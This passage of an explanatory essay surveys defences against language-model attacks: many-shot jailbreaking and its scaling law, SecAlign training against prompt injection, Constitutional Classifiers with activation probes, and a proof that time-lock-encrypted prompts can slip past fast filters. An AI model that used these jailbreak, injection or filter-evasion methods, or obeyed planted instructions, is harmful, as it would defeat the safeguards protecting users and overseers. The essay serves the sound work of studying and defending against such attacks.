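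Circuit breakers target harmful text, so they leave other exploitable directions in place. They helped a model that accepts images resist pictures designed to make it give harmful answers. But Zou and colleagues note that the method would not stop an attacker from making the same model mislabel a picture, since no label is harmful in itself.

ReFAT therefore provides the best evidence that training can make a computation stop relying on an exploitable direction with little loss of capability. The evidence is incomplete, because Yu and colleagues measured utility with MMLU, MT-Bench and XSTest, while the largest losses from latent adversarial training appeared in mathematics and instruction following. Running GSM8K and IFEval on the ReFAT model and its control, both in chat format, would show whether ReFAT avoids those losses. Fine-tuning both models briefly on ordinary data would show whether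 the new way of refusing lasts.

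## What if the exploited ability is itself the useful one?

Some attacks exploit only abilities that users want. A model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt can also learn bad behaviour from them, and a model that follows written instructions may follow ones that an attacker has planted in a document. Removing either ability would make the model much less useful. A defender therefore has to change the model to prevent the harmful use while keeping the ability, or leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs.

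### Learning from examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word. Agarwal et al. (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that large numbers of examples can override biases from pretraining and work about as well as fine-tuning.

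Examples can override safety training too. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), studied prompts containing many examples of an assistant behaving badly. A handful of examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but a few hundred worked consistently. If P is the probability of a particular harmful answer after n examples, the average of −log P followed a power law:

average of −log P = C n^(−α) + K

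The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. C measures how unlikely that answer is at the start, α measures how quickly the model learns from the examples, and K is the level at which the curve flattens. The same kind of formula fitted ordinary in-context learning on trivia, logic and common-sense questions. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α, so the models that learned fastest from examples were also the easiest to attack this way.

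A defence can raise C or lower α, and the two have very different effects. With K at zero, the number of examples needed to bring the left side down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

If training doubles C and α is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples, which is an obstacle only if the prompt has a length limit. If training brings α close to zero, extra examples stop helping.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C and left α almost unchanged. Training aimed at this attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, did the same. Shorter prompt limits would help, but users want to supply long documents. Adding a warning before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test, though Anil and colleagues didn't measure its effect on ordinary prompts.

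They suggest that blocking the attack without harming in-context learning may be hard if the same circuits produce both kinds of learning. The shared formula is only weak evidence that the circuits are the same, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives another formula by assuming that the model updates the probability of each task it might be doing. On GPT-2 models, this formula fitted as well as the existing laws.

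The Bayesian account helps explain why safety training might be so easy to undo. Suppose training cuts the initial odds of the hypothesis "this assistant complies with everything" by a factor of a thousand, and each harmful example doubles them. Ten examples would then cancel the effect of the training. A lasting defence would have to change how much the model infers from each harmful example.

### Blocking one use of in-context learning

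In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) flattened the curve by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained the attack followed by a proper answer, others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the fine-tuned model's answers appropriate under the longest attacks that fit in the prompt.

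| Behaviour in the examples | Similar examples used in training? | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests, first set | Yes | 56% | 98% |
| Answering harmful requests, second set | No | 71% | 99% |
| Answering harmful requests, third set | No | 79% | 96% |
| Insulting the user | Yes | 4% | 100% |

In the test of in-context learning, the model saw strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "odds" and "evens". It had to work out the rule from up to 64 examples, with no instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error.

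The only visible loss was in long ordinary conversations, where Claude preferred the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Claude found both models' replies equally appropriate when it judged them separately, so the difference seems to be stylistic. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied training conversations would reduce it.

They also tried steering with vectors meant to mark text as the user's or the model's own. Every version either weakened the attack too little or also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. In this direct comparison of activation editing and retraining on one model, only retraining separated the harmful use from the ability. A plausible reason is that a fixed vector can't adjust to what the examples contain.

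The separation may not hold for longer prompts. In these tests, Llama's prompts could hold at most 8,192 tokens, or about 48 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that, on the first set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues had already cited models that accept prompts of 10 million tokens.

The test of in-context learning was also easy to pass, because nothing in the model's training conflicts with labelling ones and zeros. The attack, however, depends on examples overriding what the model learned earlier. Agarwal et al. found that such overriding is useful, for example when a task contradicts a bias from pretraining. A stricter test would give the fine-tuned model harmless examples that go against its habits, such as film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped. If it learned these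 more slowly than the original model, the defence would have weakened a useful ability.

### Obeying the right instructions

Applications often give a language model a web page, an email or a file along with the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes an instruction into that material and the model follows it instead of the user's request. The attack exploits instruction following, the ability that declined as CC-Delta made models safer. Weakening that ability in general would be a poor defence, because the model would also follow the user's instructions less reliably.

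*SecAlign* (2024) presents a way to train models to obey instructions only from the right source. Special markers separate the user's instruction from the data, and a filter deletes any copies of those markers from the data. Each training prompt x has a second instruction injected into its data, and comes with two answers. Answer y₁ responds to the user's instruction and y₂ to the injected one. Training then reduces

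loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours y₁ over y₂ more strongly than it did at the start. This method, direct preference optimisation, is also common in ordinary safety training. It is easier to apply here because the correct answer depends on where an instruction appears, so nobody has to judge whether the instruction is harmful.

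On Llama 3 8B, SecAlign cut the success rate of the strongest attack tested to 8% without reducing utility. It also preserved utility on the other models tested, even when its training data came from a different domain than the original instruction-training data.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) improves the recipe by varying the position of the injected instruction, so the model can't learn to ignore only one part of the data. It also has the starting model write both answers, so the model can learn which instruction to follow without having to imitate anyone else's style. Both changes are meant to avoid altering anything unrelated to security, and they significantly improved the balance between security and utility. The trained model takes no extra computation to run.

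However, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports breaking fine-tuning defences of this kind with attacks designed around the model's architecture. The unchanged utility scores show that a model can learn to ignore many planted instructions while still following its user's, but a defence strong enough to withstand the newer attacks might reduce utility.

A strict separation of instructions from data would also rule out some requests that people make. A user may ask an assistant to work through the to-do list in a file, or to install a program by following its manual. In both cases the instructions are in the data, and the user wants the model to follow them. To tell these cases from an attack, the model has to work out what the user meant to authorise, which is harder than checking which side of a marker the text is on.

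### Putting the check outside the model

A developer can have a second system screen the model's conversations instead of changing the model. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

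*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the compute this requires. The earlier system classified prompts and answers separately, so an answer in coded language could look harmless. The new system uses an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save compute, a lighter classifier screens every exchange first and passes only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

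In the final design, the first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's activations across all layers. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model with 4 billion parameters. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

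| System | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

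Anthropic reports that the final system requires about 1% extra computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. It also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the reimplemented version of the earlier system in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the fall is about a third against that baseline.

The gain in robustness is also less certain than the table suggests, because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. They found only one in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have found at most one about 12% of the time, assuming each find is independent. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain, in over 1,700 hours. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find some in the two-stage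 system without a probe, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, which is why combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers. Other developers use similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a two-stage system whose probe was trained partly on harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

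### Low average costs and high local ones

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. False alarms can be hundreds of times more common on requests close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a linear classifier that reads the activations of diffusion language models, which write by refining many tokens at once. The classifier let through 3.31% of attacks and blocked 15.56% of the requests in XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless. More powerful classifiers did only slightly better, letting through 2.84% and 3.01% of attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

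Filters also block more useful work when they cover more subjects. The classifiers in the table covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and for most of biology and chemistry, and sent flagged requests to a weaker model. These classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because a session can contain many queries, but biologists lost access to the stronger model for most of their work.

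Later that month, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response to a reported bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. This inconveniences ordinary users, but it means an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material of little danger.

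Better filters can reduce this loss of useful ability. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that adding training examples based on rules about harmless topics improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifier learned to separate harmful from harmless requests more precisely. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer diversions to the weaker model for biology queries. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions for cybersecurity.

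After the August update, Fable 5 still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. In these fields, the exploited knowledge is often also the useful knowledge. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request, neither a classifier nor a change to the model can distinguish them by the text. Anthropic instead checks who is asking, through programmes that give approved researchers access with fewer restrictions.

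### Can an outside filter always work?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably block harmful prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even on many computers at once.

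The standard example asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Someone who does know them can shrink the exponent first. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, which is 7 × 11. Solving the puzzle the long way takes ten squarings and gives 16. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the shortcut still takes a moment, but the long way takes billions of steps that have to be done in order.

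In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The result looks like random bits. The attacker then feeds these bits to a program that writes innocent prompts and normally uses random bits to choose its words. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

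A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this disguised prompt from an innocent one, so it must block both at nearly the same rate. If it lets through 99% of innocent prompts, it also lets through about 99% of disguised ones. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as powerful as the model wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer who could trust such a filter might as well use it in place of the model.

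They also prove that filters with more computing time fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a similar model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the similar model's harmful answers from its harmless ones. The proof uses a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the model takes to answer. A criminal who wanted readable instructions would gain nothing from an answer that depends on such a puzzle, so the theorem is more relevant to harm that nobody can recognise in advance, such as the hidden consequences of a business plan.

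The theorem on prompts guarantees that filtering fails for some possible model, but it doesn't show that filtering fails for any model in use. Ball and colleagues accept that their model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their model searches every prompt for a hidden message without being asked. An ordinary model would need to be told to decode something, and a filter could detect that instruction. Real attackers have a weaker form of this advantage whenever the model can read a cipher that the filter can't, but a developer can respond by improving the filter. The proof gives no estimate of how often such attacks would succeed or what resources they would require.

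The theorem also covers only filters that have no access to the model's internal computation when they are in use. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads activations. If a model did solve a puzzle and recover a harmful request, the request would have to be represented somewhere in its activations, and the probe could check for it there without solving the puzzle. The exchange classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and an answer that is useful to an ordinary attacker is usually readable. Either method could still fail, since a model could represent the recovered request in a form that a linear probe can't detect.
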